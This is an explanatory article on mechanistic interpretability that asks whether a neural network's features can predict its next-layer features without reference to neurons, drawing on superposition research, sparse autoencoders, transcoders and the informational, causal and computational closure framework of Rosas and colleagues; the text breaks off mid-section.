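# Superposition interference and whether a neural network can be described by its features alone

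## Neurons, features and the question of a self-contained description

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, which means identifying which internal quantities carry information and how one step of the calculation leads to the next. A large network performs billions of multiplications for every word it handles, too many for anyone to follow individually, so researchers look for larger units to describe the computation. Most of them have settled on the feature, a property such as "this text is in French" that the network is usually assumed to represent by a direction in the space of its internal numbers. It is an open problem whether descriptions in terms of features are self-contained, meaning that someone who knows which features are active at one layer, and how strongly, could correctly work out the features at the next layer without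 going back to the neurons.

### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a given layer for a given input is called the activation, written h. A neuron is a single entry of such a list, in a layer that applies the same simple nonlinear function to each entry separately. Its value is that function applied to a weighted sum of the incoming numbers. One common choice of function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

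Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back in. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads come first and move information between positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something from the vector at a noun ten words back. (Where attention matters, h therefore has to cover the vectors at all positions.) Then comes the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which contains the neurons and works on each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*,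 set the two steps out in this form, with x for the vector at one position:

x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a network with identical behaviour. Neurons are different because ReLU acts on each one separately, which singles out those axes and gives some reason to hope that a neuron stands for something.

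### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Individual neurons in image classifiers often respond to a single recognisable feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in a network called InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one particular angle. They could see from the weights how simpler line and curve detectors feed these neurons. They then set all the weights by hand according to that understanding, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. But the same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images synthesised to excite this neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so its response is not explained by some subtle quality that cats and cars share.

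Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and they are common in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in another small language model, according to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Tracing a computation through such neurons is harder still. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

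Crowding is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. A network has more properties worth representing than it has neurons, so training spreads the properties over the neurons available. But crowding is not the only cause. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-or-off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, A, B, C and D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network is right whenever A occurs and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

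*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows that a simple rotation can also make neurons respond to several properties. If two properties lie on perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both properties. The two properties still occupy two dimensions, and reversing the rotation separates them perfectly. The number of polysemantic neurons is therefore a poor measure of superposition.

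The case against neurons has also weakened somewhat recently. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, confirm that neurons are polysemantic over the broad range of their activation. At the very top of that range, however, the inputs that activate a neuron are about as coherent as those that activate the learned units researchers have used to replace neurons.

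### Features as directions, and superposition

Those learned units rest on a picture of what an activation is made of. Suppose the network represents a list of features with values f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero on any given input, and gives each feature a direction w₁, w₂ and so on in activation space. The activation is then the sum of the directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … = Wf

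where the columns of the matrix W are the directions. For a text that is strongly French and mentions a dog in passing, h might be 2 times the "French" direction plus 0.5 times the "dog" direction. The features themselves can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text. Only the step from feature values to activation is linear, and even that is a hypothesis. In some language models the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, according to work that Shi and colleagues review, and researchers still dispute whether to read such a circle as one curved feature or as several straight ones.

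It is also hard to say what counts as a feature. Olah's short 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, considers several definitions. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong. If a feature has to be a property that people can articulate, the definition excludes anything a network represents that humans do not understand. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation breaks up or, as a variant, as whatever a network would ideally give a neuron of its own if it had enough neurons. These last two definitions make features facts about the network rather than about the person studying it. A self-contained description needs a definition of this kind, because a network may not compute in terms of the properties people find easiest to name.

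A 500-dimensional space has at most 500 mutually perpendicular directions. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap somewhat, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, few are active together, and the benefit of representing more features can outweigh the interference.

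The word "superposition" was in use by 2020, when Olah and colleagues applied it to circuits that spread a feature across many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the first clear demonstration in trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and knew of no earlier unambiguous one. They invented the features so that they would know the right answer in advance. In one experiment, each input x was a list of 20 features. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and later features mattered less to the training score. The network had to compress the list to five numbers, h = Wx, and then recover it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is the transpose of the matrix W and b is a list of adjustable offsets.

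Without the ReLU, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. It did the same with the ReLU when the features were nearly always present. As the experimenters made the features sparser, the network began to store more than five, along directions that were no longer perpendicular. In a smaller version with two dimensions, five equally important and sparse features formed a regular pentagon.

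These are tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how much carries over to real ones. Based on the results, they proposed that a network with superposition noisily simulates a much larger, sparser network that has one neuron per feature and no interference. If the simulation were perfect, the feature-level description would be that larger network, with its own weights and rules. Whether a description in terms of features can be self-contained depends largely on how much the noise disrupts those rules.

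### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

In a toy model the experimenter knows the features. In a real network nobody does, and the standard tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that researchers train on recorded activations of the first. It works in two steps. An encoder computes a long list of numbers z from the activation, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the list:

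z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

U and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and each column of D is a direction in activation space. The entries of z are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than dimensions in h. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion recorded activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

An autoencoder with that many latents could rebuild h in many uninformative ways. The training objective constrains it by adding two penalties, one for the squared distance between h and ĥ and one for the total size of the latents. The second penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Increasing it leaves fewer active latents for a person to read, but makes ĥ a less accurate copy of h. Some later designs drop this penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest latents, which makes the trade-off explicit but doesn't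 remove it. The reconstruction error is the part of h that the latents fail to reproduce.

Bricken and colleagues used a simple encoder, one matrix followed by a ReLU, partly because it is much weaker than other methods for finding sparse codes. A powerful iterative method might recover information that is present in the activation but that the network's own layers, which are little more than matrices and simple nonlinearities, could never access. That choice seems sound for a description that is supposed to follow the network's own computation, although the encoder's resemblance to an MLP does not guarantee that the network uses the latents.

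Latents and features are easy to confuse, and the literature often uses one word for both. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call the learned units features, on the grounds that the word better captures their role in a computation. Shi and colleagues keep "latent" for the learned unit, because whether it matches a feature of the network is the very thing that needs showing. The second usage is the safer one here. A researcher picks the number of latents before training starts, so a dictionary with 30 million of them is no evidence that the network has 30 million features. ("Dictionary" is the general name for a trained encoder and decoder of this kind.)

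A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one place in the network, but not how the network gets from that activation to the next. Suppose one dictionary covers the input of an MLP and another covers its output. Working out how a latent in the first affects a latent in the second still requires going through the neurons in between, and the answer changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence may show that this latent helps activate a later one, but not whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish latent fires in other sentences without the later one activating.

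Their remedy is the transcoder, which has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, with an encoder, sparse latents and a decoder, but is trained to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore imitates the MLP's computation and replaces the neurons that performed it. The direct effect of a latent in one transcoder on a latent in a later one, at the same position in the text, is then the product of two factors. The first is the earlier latent's activation, which depends on the input. The second is the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector, which is the same for every input.

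Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing a network's MLPs with either kind of transcoder produces what they call a replacement model. This appears to be what a feature-level description should look like, because fixed weights connect latents to latents without any neurons. But the replacement model may not follow the original network closely enough to count as a description of it.

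### Gases, programs and networks

A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules. If a piston slowly halves its volume while the temperature stays the same, the pressure doubles, and we can predict this without knowing where any molecule is. Temperature is proportional to the average squared speed of the molecules, so an immense number of different molecular arrangements share one temperature, and the differences between them do not affect the prediction. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, describes theories of this sort as self-contained and predictive. This one works only when the gas is near equilibrium, at least locally, and contains many molecules. Rizi estimates that the temperature of N particles is uncertain by a fraction of about 1/√N, or a few parts in a trillion for 10²³ molecules and a tenth for a hundred.

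If neurons correspond to molecules, and features to pressure and temperature, the question is whether a network's next features can be predicted from its current ones in the same way. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, gives the general condition that an observer can predict the large-scale level without additional information about the small-scale details. The precise versions of this condition are called closure. Pressure and temperature replace 10²² numbers with two, whereas a list of features is typically longer than the activation it describes, so any saving comes from only a few features being active at a time.

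The answer matters because much of interpretability treats a network as a program to be decompiled. Olah compares the weights to the compiled binary, the activations to the computer's memory, and features to the variables. A line such as y = x + 5 is informative only if y depends on x and nothing else. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about ordinary software. When a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the state of the electrons in the transistors. If c sometimes changed with the electrons, the source code would be an unreliable guide to the machine, however sensible each line looked. Similarly, if a network's features depended on neuron-level detail that the features leave out, somebody could label every feature correctly and still mispredict what the network does next.

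The question of whether features alone can describe a network hardly arose for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, because those features were individual neurons, so a rule about the features was also a rule about the neurons. When features don't correspond to individual neurons, there are three questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether the features determine the network's next state. If h = Wf held exactly, they would, almost trivially, because the features fix the activation and the activation fixes everything the network does afterwards. But computing the next state this way means rebuilding the activation and running it through every neuron, which saves no work. The second question is therefore whether a rule from features to features can be written without using the neurons' own weights. The third is whether people could understand such a rule. A dictionary of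 a million latents has a trillion ordered pairs, and if most pairs needed their own coefficient, the rule would be much too long for anyone to learn anything from it, even if it didn't refer to neurons.

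## Informational, causal and computational closure

There is an exact test of whether a description of a Markov chain predicts itself. A Markov chain is a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Suppose a chain has three states, a, b and c, and an observer sees a 0 whenever the chain is in a or b, and a 1 whenever it is in c. If a and b both move to c with probability 0.3, then after a 0 the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.3, and knowing whether the chain was in a or b would not change that forecast. Rosas and colleagues, who use a chain of this kind as their smallest example, show that a and b need only have the same probability of moving to c. They can differ in other ways. For instance, the chain might go from a to b far more often than from b to a.

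Now suppose that b moves to c with probability 0.1 instead. The right forecast after a 0 then depends on the hidden state, which the earlier symbols help to identify. For example, let a stay put with probability 0.2 and move to b with probability 0.5, let b stay put with probability 0.9, and let c always move to a. The first 0 after a 1 always comes from a, so the chance that a 1 comes next is 0.3. After a second 0 in a row, the chain is probably in b, and the chance of a 1 is about 0.16. After a third it is about 0.11, and it keeps falling towards 0.1. The observer can improve the forecast by counting zeros, but somebody who sees the states will still do better.

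A Markov chain is lumpable if grouping its states produces another Markov chain. It is strongly lumpable if this holds for every choice of starting probabilities, with the same transition probabilities each time, and weakly lumpable if it holds for at least one. The chain in which a and b both move to c with probability 0.3 is strongly lumpable. Most groupings break the Markov property, as Rosas and colleagues point out, so a description should be shown to be self-contained in each case, not assumed to be.

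### Causal states and the two machines

Many processes have a longer memory than a Markov chain, and for these the framework needs a definition of state that depends on the whole past. It uses the causal state, which comes from computational mechanics, a theory that the physicist Jim Crutchfield pioneered. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if each possible future has the same probability after either one. A fair coin has one causal state, because earlier tosses don't change the odds of later ones. A sequence that endlessly repeats red, green, blue has three causal states, one for each color.

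The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the epsilon-machine (ε-machine) of the process. The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines the ε-machine as the unique smallest machine of this kind that generates the process. A natural measure of its size is the entropy of its causal states, which *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) interprets as the amount of information the process stores.

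When a and b both move to c with probability 0.3 (and c always moves to a), the record of 0s and 1s has two causal states, one for each symbol. If b instead moves to c with probability 0.1, the record has infinitely many causal states, because each additional zero changes the forecast a little. The underlying chain still has only three states. Rosas and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which the detailed process has a two-state ε-machine and a grouped version of it has an infinite one. Throwing away detail can therefore make a process harder to describe, even though fewer variables remain.

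Let X denote the detailed process and Z the grouped one, so that Zₜ = f(Xₜ) for some coarse-graining f. The ε-machine of Z uses only the past of Z. Rosas and colleagues pair it with the upsilon-machine (υ-machine, from "underlying"), which uses the past of X to predict the future of Z. Two detailed pasts share a state of the υ-machine if they give the same forecast for Z, even if their forecasts for X differ. This is the coarsest grouping of detailed pasts that loses no information about the future of Z. In the chain where b's probability is 0.1, the υ-machine has three states, a, b and c. When both probabilities are 0.3, it has two, because the difference between a and b doesn't affect the future of the 0s and 1s.

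### The three closures

Informational closure compares how well the two levels predict Z. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Z is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

for futures of every length. The right-hand side can never be smaller, because anybody who has the past of X can compute the past of Z from it. In the chain where b's probability is 0.1, the whole past of the 0s and 1s carries about 0.044 bits about the next symbol, and the hidden state carries about 0.048. The grouped description is not closed, although it captures about nine-tenths of what anyone could predict.

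Z is causally closed if its ε-machine and its υ-machine have the same states up to relabelling, so that every distinction in the past of X that matters for the future of Z is also visible in Z. Rosas and colleagues take this to mean that someone who wants to control Z needs only to set Z, and gains nothing from also arranging the lower-level details of X.

Their first theorem proves that matching two machines state by state is equivalent to matching two amounts of information, although the first looks like a stronger demand. This holds for any coarse-graining, including those that depend on the past of X as well as its present. If the machines match, they predict equally well. For the converse, the states of Z's ε-machine also group the detailed pasts of X. If these states predict Z as well as the full past of X does, then the υ-machine, which is the coarsest grouping that does this, can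 differ from the ε-machine only by merging some of its states. But the ε-machine is the smallest optimal predictor built from Z's own past, so merging any two of its states would make its predictions worse. The two machines are therefore the same.

Computational closure concerns how the machines at the two levels fit together. An ε-machine is also an automaton, like the controller of a lift: the present state and the next input fix the next state, with the observed symbols as inputs. Now blur the inputs, so that some symbols become indistinguishable. The automaton usually stops being deterministic, since a blurred input no longer settles where it goes. In some cases grouping its states as well restores determinism. For a grouped process Z, computational closure means that the causal states E′ of Z are a function of the causal states E of X:

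E′ₜ = f*(Eₜ)

One can then get from X to E′ by either grouping the data with f and building the ε-machine of the grouped data, or building the ε-machine of X and grouping its states with f*. Both routes give the same result, so the diagram of these four steps commutes. The theory of the coarse level is then a coarsened version of the theory of the fine level.

According to the second theorem, causal closure implies computational closure if Z depends only on the present state of X. A causal state of X then fixes the forecast for everything X will do, and so for everything Z will do. So the states of the υ-machine are groups of X's causal states. Causal closure makes the υ-machine identical to Z's ε-machine, so the ε-machine's states are also groups of X's causal states. The argument fails if Z also depends on past states of X. For example, if X is a series of coin tosses and Z reports each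 toss one step late, X has a single causal state, but the υ-machine has to record the latest toss.

### A process that looks closed and is not

The converse of the second theorem is false. Rosas and colleagues give a counterexample, adapted from earlier work, that uses a four-state chain. From state 1 or 3, the chain moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from state 2 or 4, it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. States 1 and 2 form group A, states 3 and 4 form group B, and all four states are equally likely at the start.

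To an observer who sees only the letters, the sequence looks like fair coin tosses. If the present letter is A, states 1 and 2 are equally likely, however long the record of past letters is, and state 1 leads to another A while state 2 leads to B. The ε-machine of the letters therefore has a single state. The ε-machine of the full chain has two, because states 1 and 3 have the same future, as do states 2 and 4. Merging these two gives the single state that computational closure requires. But someone who knows the present state of the chain can predict the next letter with certainty. The next letter carries one bit of information, and the observer of the letters misses all of it at every step.

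A statistician who had only the letters would correctly conclude that no model of them could predict better than chance, and would have no sign that a better forecast existed. Likewise, how regular any coarse description looks by itself is no evidence that it is informationally closed. The only way to test for closure is to check whether the finer level improves the forecast.

### What lumpability guarantees

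The third theorem applies lumpability to causal states, which always form a Markov chain even if the process itself does not. If the causal states of X are strongly lumpable under some grouping, the grouped process is informationally closed. Conversely, if Z depends only on the present state of X and is informationally closed, then the causal states are strongly lumpable. Both directions assume that the ε-machine can get from any of its states to any other and does not run through them in a fixed cycle. Weak lumpability guarantees only computational closure. (Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges* connects strong lumpability with computational closure, which understates what it buys.)

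Strong lumpability depends only on the transition probabilities, but weak lumpability also depends on where the process starts, so it is easier to break. For example, if the four-state chain is certain to start in state 1, the second letter is always A, so the letters are no longer fair coin tosses.

Informational closure also allows Z's entire past to be used in predicting its future. Suppose a process cycles through states a, b, c and d forever, and an observer sees A for the first two states and B for the others. The record is AABBAABB and so on. Its last two letters determine everything that follows, so the detailed states add nothing, and the record is informationally closed. But the present letter alone does not determine the next one. A rule that takes only the present features as input has to satisfy the stricter condition that the present coarse state predicts the next coarse state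 as well as the present detailed state does. For a stationary Markov chain that can reach all its states and has no fixed cycle, this condition is equivalent to strong lumpability.

### Memory retrieval in a Hopfield network

Among the case studies of Rosas and colleagues, the nearest to the subject of neural features is the Hopfield network, a classic model of associative memory. It has n neurons, each of which is on (+1) or off (−1), and it stores m patterns of such values. Write X(i) for the state of neuron i and q(μ, i) for its value in pattern μ. The connection between neurons i and j is

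w(i, j) = (1/n) Σ_μ q(μ, i) q(μ, j)

so neurons that agree in most patterns excite each other. At each step every neuron adds up its inputs and switches on with a probability that rises with the total. A network that starts near a stored pattern tends to settle into it.

The coarse description consists of m numbers, one for each pattern, which measure how closely the present state resembles it:

Z(μ) = (1/n) Σ_i q(μ, i) X(i)

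This is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for the exact opposite and near 0 for an unrelated state. Substituting the formula for the connections into the total input of neuron j gives

Σ_i w(i, j) X(i) = Σ_μ q(μ, j) Z(μ)

The right-hand side does not contain the states of the individual neurons. Each neuron's probability of switching on depends on the present state only through the m similarities, so these also determine the probabilities of the next similarities. Z is therefore informationally closed, and by the first two theorems it is also causally and computationally closed. This holds even when the patterns are not perpendicular, so that the similarities are readouts along overlapping directions, much like features in superposition.

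This is because whoever builds the network computes its connections from the patterns. Training an ordinary network does not guarantee the same. The example also shows that coarse variables can determine the next state even when the law governing them depends on information about the neurons. Calculating how the similarities will change requires knowing how many neurons have each combination of values across the stored patterns. With five patterns there are 32 combinations, so a table of 32 counts can replace a network of any size. With 24 patterns there are almost 17 million combinations, far more than the number of neurons in a small network, so the table saves nothing for a network of that size.

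Exact closure also depends on the connection from each neuron to itself, which the formula for w(i, j) includes. Many versions of the model, including the one in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* by Rosas (2025), set these connections to zero, which adds the term −(m/n) X(j) to the input to neuron j. The similarities then no longer fix the neurons' probabilities exactly, so closure becomes approximate. The added term is small if the network stores few patterns for its size.

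### Closure from symmetry

The 2024 framework defines closed levels but doesn't explain where they come from. Rosas proposes that they can arise from symmetry. He proves that if a set of relabellings leaves all the transition probabilities of a Markov process unchanged, then a variable that records everything about a state except the differences between its relabelled versions is informationally closed. In the Ehrenfest model of a gas, for example, molecules sit in two connected chambers, and at each step a randomly chosen molecule may switch sides. Swapping the names of two molecules doesn't change the rules, so the current number of molecules in one chamber is as good a predictor of future numbers as a full list of the molecules' positions.

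Smaller sets of relabellings give finer closed levels, so one process can have a hierarchy of them. To illustrate this, Rosas stored 24 patterns in Hopfield networks of 20 by 20 neurons: the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections. One coarse level keeps only the identity of the letter, and another also keeps whether it is mirrored. He used the state of each level to predict its own state 250 steps later, and these levels did much better than random groupings of the same size. That supports the idea that symmetry identifies good variables, but random groupings are easy to beat, and the comparison does not measure how much the individual neurons would have improved the predictions.

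Symmetry is also sufficient for closure but not necessary. In the three-state chain where a and b both move to c with probability 0.3, a and b may differ in how often each moves to the other. Exchanging them can then change the rules a great deal, but the grouping is still closed. A system with no visible symmetry can therefore have closure, though it will be harder to find.

### Noise, constants and other trivial cases

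A description can be informationally closed and still be useless. Suppose X consists of an interesting process and a stream of pure noise, and Z records only the noise. Neither the past of Z nor the past of X helps predict the noise, so both sides of the equation are zero and Z is closed. Every X also has two trivial closed descriptions. If Z is a constant, both sides are again zero, and if Z is the full description X, the two sides are equal because Z and X are identical.

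Rosas and colleagues recognise this and handle it by examining the ε-machine of a closed level. Noise and constants both have a single causal state, so the framework classes them as computationally trivial. The classification can separate variables that look alike, such as the parity of a row of cells under two different cellular automaton rules. A cellular automaton updates a row of 0s and 1s by a fixed rule, and the row's parity is whether its total is odd or even. Under rule 150, each cell becomes 1 if the sum of itself and its two neighbours is odd, and 0 if it is even. Each old cell enters three of these sums, so the row's parity never changes and preserves one bit of information about the starting row. Under rule 60, each old cell enters only two sums, so the row's parity is always even after the first step. Parity is conserved and closed under both rules, but it stores information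 only under rule 150.

The ε-machine also reveals duplicate levels. If X contains two copies of one process, each copy is a closed level, so counting closed levels alone would give two even though there is only one computation.

Other accounts make usefulness part of the definition. *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) requires a coarse theory to predict accurately from much less data than the detailed description contains. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) weighs the information a description retains about the future against the memory it needs, and adds an explicit non-triviality condition. On that account, regrouping pasts into causal states is an improvement only if it reduces the memory needed and keeps some predictive information. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist whose theory of emergence predates the framework of Rosas and colleagues, told Quanta Magazine that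 his group requires more causal information at the coarse level than at the fine one, while they require only as much.

These additional conditions also matter for a feature-level description. Closure would show that a list of features leaves out nothing relevant, but not that the list or its rules are short.

### What "causal" means here

The word "causal" in causal closure can mislead, because causal states group pasts by what they predict, and a good predictor need not be a cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Rosas and colleagues say that their causal states support claims about interventions only if X is fully observed or, as they also put it, if interventions respect the conditional probabilities that describe X. Otherwise the states are causes only in the economist Clive Granger's sense, meaning that they improve a forecast. The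 complex-systems researcher Chris Adami has a more basic objection. He told Quanta Magazine that he is uncomfortable with the idea of a coarse level driving a fine one, since "the macroscale is just degrees of freedom that you've invented". This counts against saying that a level causes its own future, but it does not affect the equality of mutual informations, which is a claim about prediction.

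A neural network is a favourable case for testing closure, because researchers can read and set every number in it. But a description that predicts the network's recorded behaviour can still fail under intervention, because mutual information depends on which states actually occur. Suppose the next value of a coarse variable depends on a quantity that the description omits, and that quantity has the same value on every recorded input. The quantity then contributes nothing to the mutual information, so the description passes the test for informational closure. The description fails once an experimenter or an unusual input changes that quantity.

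Experiments suggest that this is a practical problem as well as a logical one. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more than thirty measures could distinguish correct high-level explanations from deliberately broken ones. It used ten simulated systems whose correct explanations were known, including a gas, a predator-prey population, a microprocessor and a small transformer compiled from a known program. In six controlled tests, the broken explanation matched the correct one on ordinary observations or failed only under particular interventions. None of the observational or information-theoretic measures consistently detected the fault. Interchange intervention accuracy, a common measure in neural network research, detected it in two of the six tests.

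Only the causal abstraction error, the measure that Méloux and colleagues designed, passed all six tests. It sets variables at both levels to corresponding values, compares the results, and also scrambles the variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The comparison somewhat favored this measure, since the tests target the failures it checks for. But scrambling the omitted variables seems necessary, because versions of the measure without that step missed faults that the full version found. Exposing an explanation that is wrong on a fraction p of inputs takes a number of interventions proportional to 1/p. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure gives only partial protection against a coarse-graining that somebody has made complicated enough to pass.

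### Approximate closure and the limits of the theory

The theorems concern exact closure, which few real systems will have. Fernando Rosas told Quanta Magazine that living things may even benefit from "leaky" levels. A heart beats in much the same way despite large differences between its cells, but a single changed letter of DNA can be catastrophic. However, the framework includes a graded measure, which is how much the past of X improves the forecast of Z beyond what the past of Z provides. For the next symbol alone, this improvement is about 0.005 bits in the three-state chain where b's probability is 0.1, and 1 bit in the four-state chain. Algorithms can also find groupings that are nearly lumpable.

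These quantities are much harder to estimate from data than to define. Rosas and colleagues say the main obstacle to applying their theory to large systems is estimating large ε-machines. Their proofs also assume that states are discrete and that the statistics stay the same over time, whereas a network's activations are continuous and each layer applies different weights.

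## What closure requires of features in a layered network

Closure is easier to state for a network than for a random process, because the activation at one layer usually fixes the next one exactly. Let F be the map from the activation h at one layer to the activation at the next. An encoder E turns h into latents z, and a second encoder E′ turns the next activation into latents z′. The latents are closed over this step if some law G satisfies

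E′(F(h)) = G(E(h))

for every activation h under consideration. On the left, the real network runs for one layer before anyone reads off the latents. On the right, somebody reads off the latents first and computes the next ones from those alone. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* states the same requirement for systems in general, and notes that neither a choice of coarse states nor a choice of coarse law is enough to meet it.

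One can test for closure without guessing G. If two activations have the same latents z but lead to different latents z′ at the next layer, no law can predict both from z, so a single such pair rules out closure. If there is no such pair, G exists, because one can define it as the table that matches each z with the z′ that follows it.

For example, let h consist of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, each 0 or 1, and let the next layer be a single neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). The neuron outputs 1 if both numbers are 1 and 0 otherwise. If z is h₁ alone, the activations (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the same latent but different successors, so there is no law. If z is the sum h₁ + h₂, the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same latent, but both lead to 0, and the law is G(z) = ReLU(z − 1).

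Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues define a level in a complex system by this kind of closed description. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) relaxes the definition to allow approximate closure, which is the realistic case for a trained network. The important quantity is then the size of the closure error, z′ − G(z).

### A separate law for each layer, covering all positions

Layers have different weights, so each needs its own encoder and its own law. A description can still be exactly closed when its law changes from step to step, as *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out. If every step is closed, applying the laws in turn gives the latents at any later layer. However, a description can be closed over two layers without being closed over each one. For example, the latents at layer 6 might record something that those at layer 5 omit and those at layer 7 don't depend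 on. The layer 5 latents would then fail to predict the layer 6 latents but could still predict the layer 7 latents.

Because of attention, z has to cover every position that the next layer can read, just as h does. In a left-to-right model, these are the current and earlier positions, since each vector depends only on the tokens up to that point, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes. With 100 active latents per token, the state for a 1,000-token text has 100,000 active values.

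### Counting the missing bits

If the latents take discrete values, for instance because somebody has rounded them, there is an exact measure of what they leave out. The conditional entropy H(z′ | z) is the average number of bits that someone who knows z still needs in order to specify z′. The information that the full activation adds to the latents is

I(h; z′ | z) = H(z′ | z) − H(z′ | h)

Rosas and colleagues use the same decomposition for quantities that never change. In a deterministic network the last term is zero, because h determines z′. The missing information is therefore H(z′ | z), which is zero exactly when z determines z′ on all inputs with nonzero probability.

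In the two-number example, suppose all four activations are equally likely and z records only h₁. Half the time, z is 0 and the next value is certainly 0. The other half, z is 1 and the next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty given z is therefore half a bit. The next value has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, so h₁ provides about 0.31 bits of information about it.

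This measure fails when values are continuous. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain why for the information that a layer carries about the network's input. If the inputs are continuous, this information is infinite, because a deterministic layer can encode unlimited detail in ever finer digits. If there are finitely many inputs, it equals the entropy of the inputs for almost every choice of weights, because different inputs then produce different activations. In a small network with 4,096 equally likely inputs, the measured information rose towards 12 bits, just enough to identify the input, as they rounded the activations more finely.

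A test of closure has the same problem. If a researcher records a million activations and each has a slightly different z, then each z appears with only one z′, so H(z′ | z) is zero and even a poor dictionary passes. Coarser rounding avoids this, but the result then depends on the rounding. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, confirmed that different roundings can support opposite conclusions about how information changes during training. They avoided this by studying networks whose own arithmetic uses so few values that the information can be calculated exactly.

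A theorem about transformers shows how little it means for one real-valued state to determine another. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with smooth components and random initial weights, different prompts give different activations at the last token with probability one, and that ordinary training preserves this. In billions of comparisons across six language models, they found no two prompts with the same activation. In principle, then, the last token's activation determines the entire prompt, and so everything the network computes from it. But a law that relied on this would have to recover the prompt from minute differences between activations and then run the network on it. Their algorithm recovers the text efficiently but needs the activations at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last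 one alone to future work.

Goldfeld and colleagues propose adding a little random noise to every neuron, so that very fine differences no longer carry information. A network for recognising handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise and about as many with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1, but about 2,200 at 0.5. The number of samples needed to estimate the information grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even for their small network, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, although 4 million gave stable results.

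For activations with thousands of dimensions, it seems more practical to fit a law G of some limited form and measure its closure error on new inputs. A small error is good evidence that closure holds approximately on inputs of that kind, but a large error is harder to interpret because the latents may still determine their successors through a law of another form.

### Determination, neurons and length

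If the latents reproduce the activation exactly, so that h = Dz + c, the trivial law that rebuilds the activation and runs the original layer is

G(z) = E′(F(Dz + c))

A law therefore exists, but F still contains every neuron in the layer.

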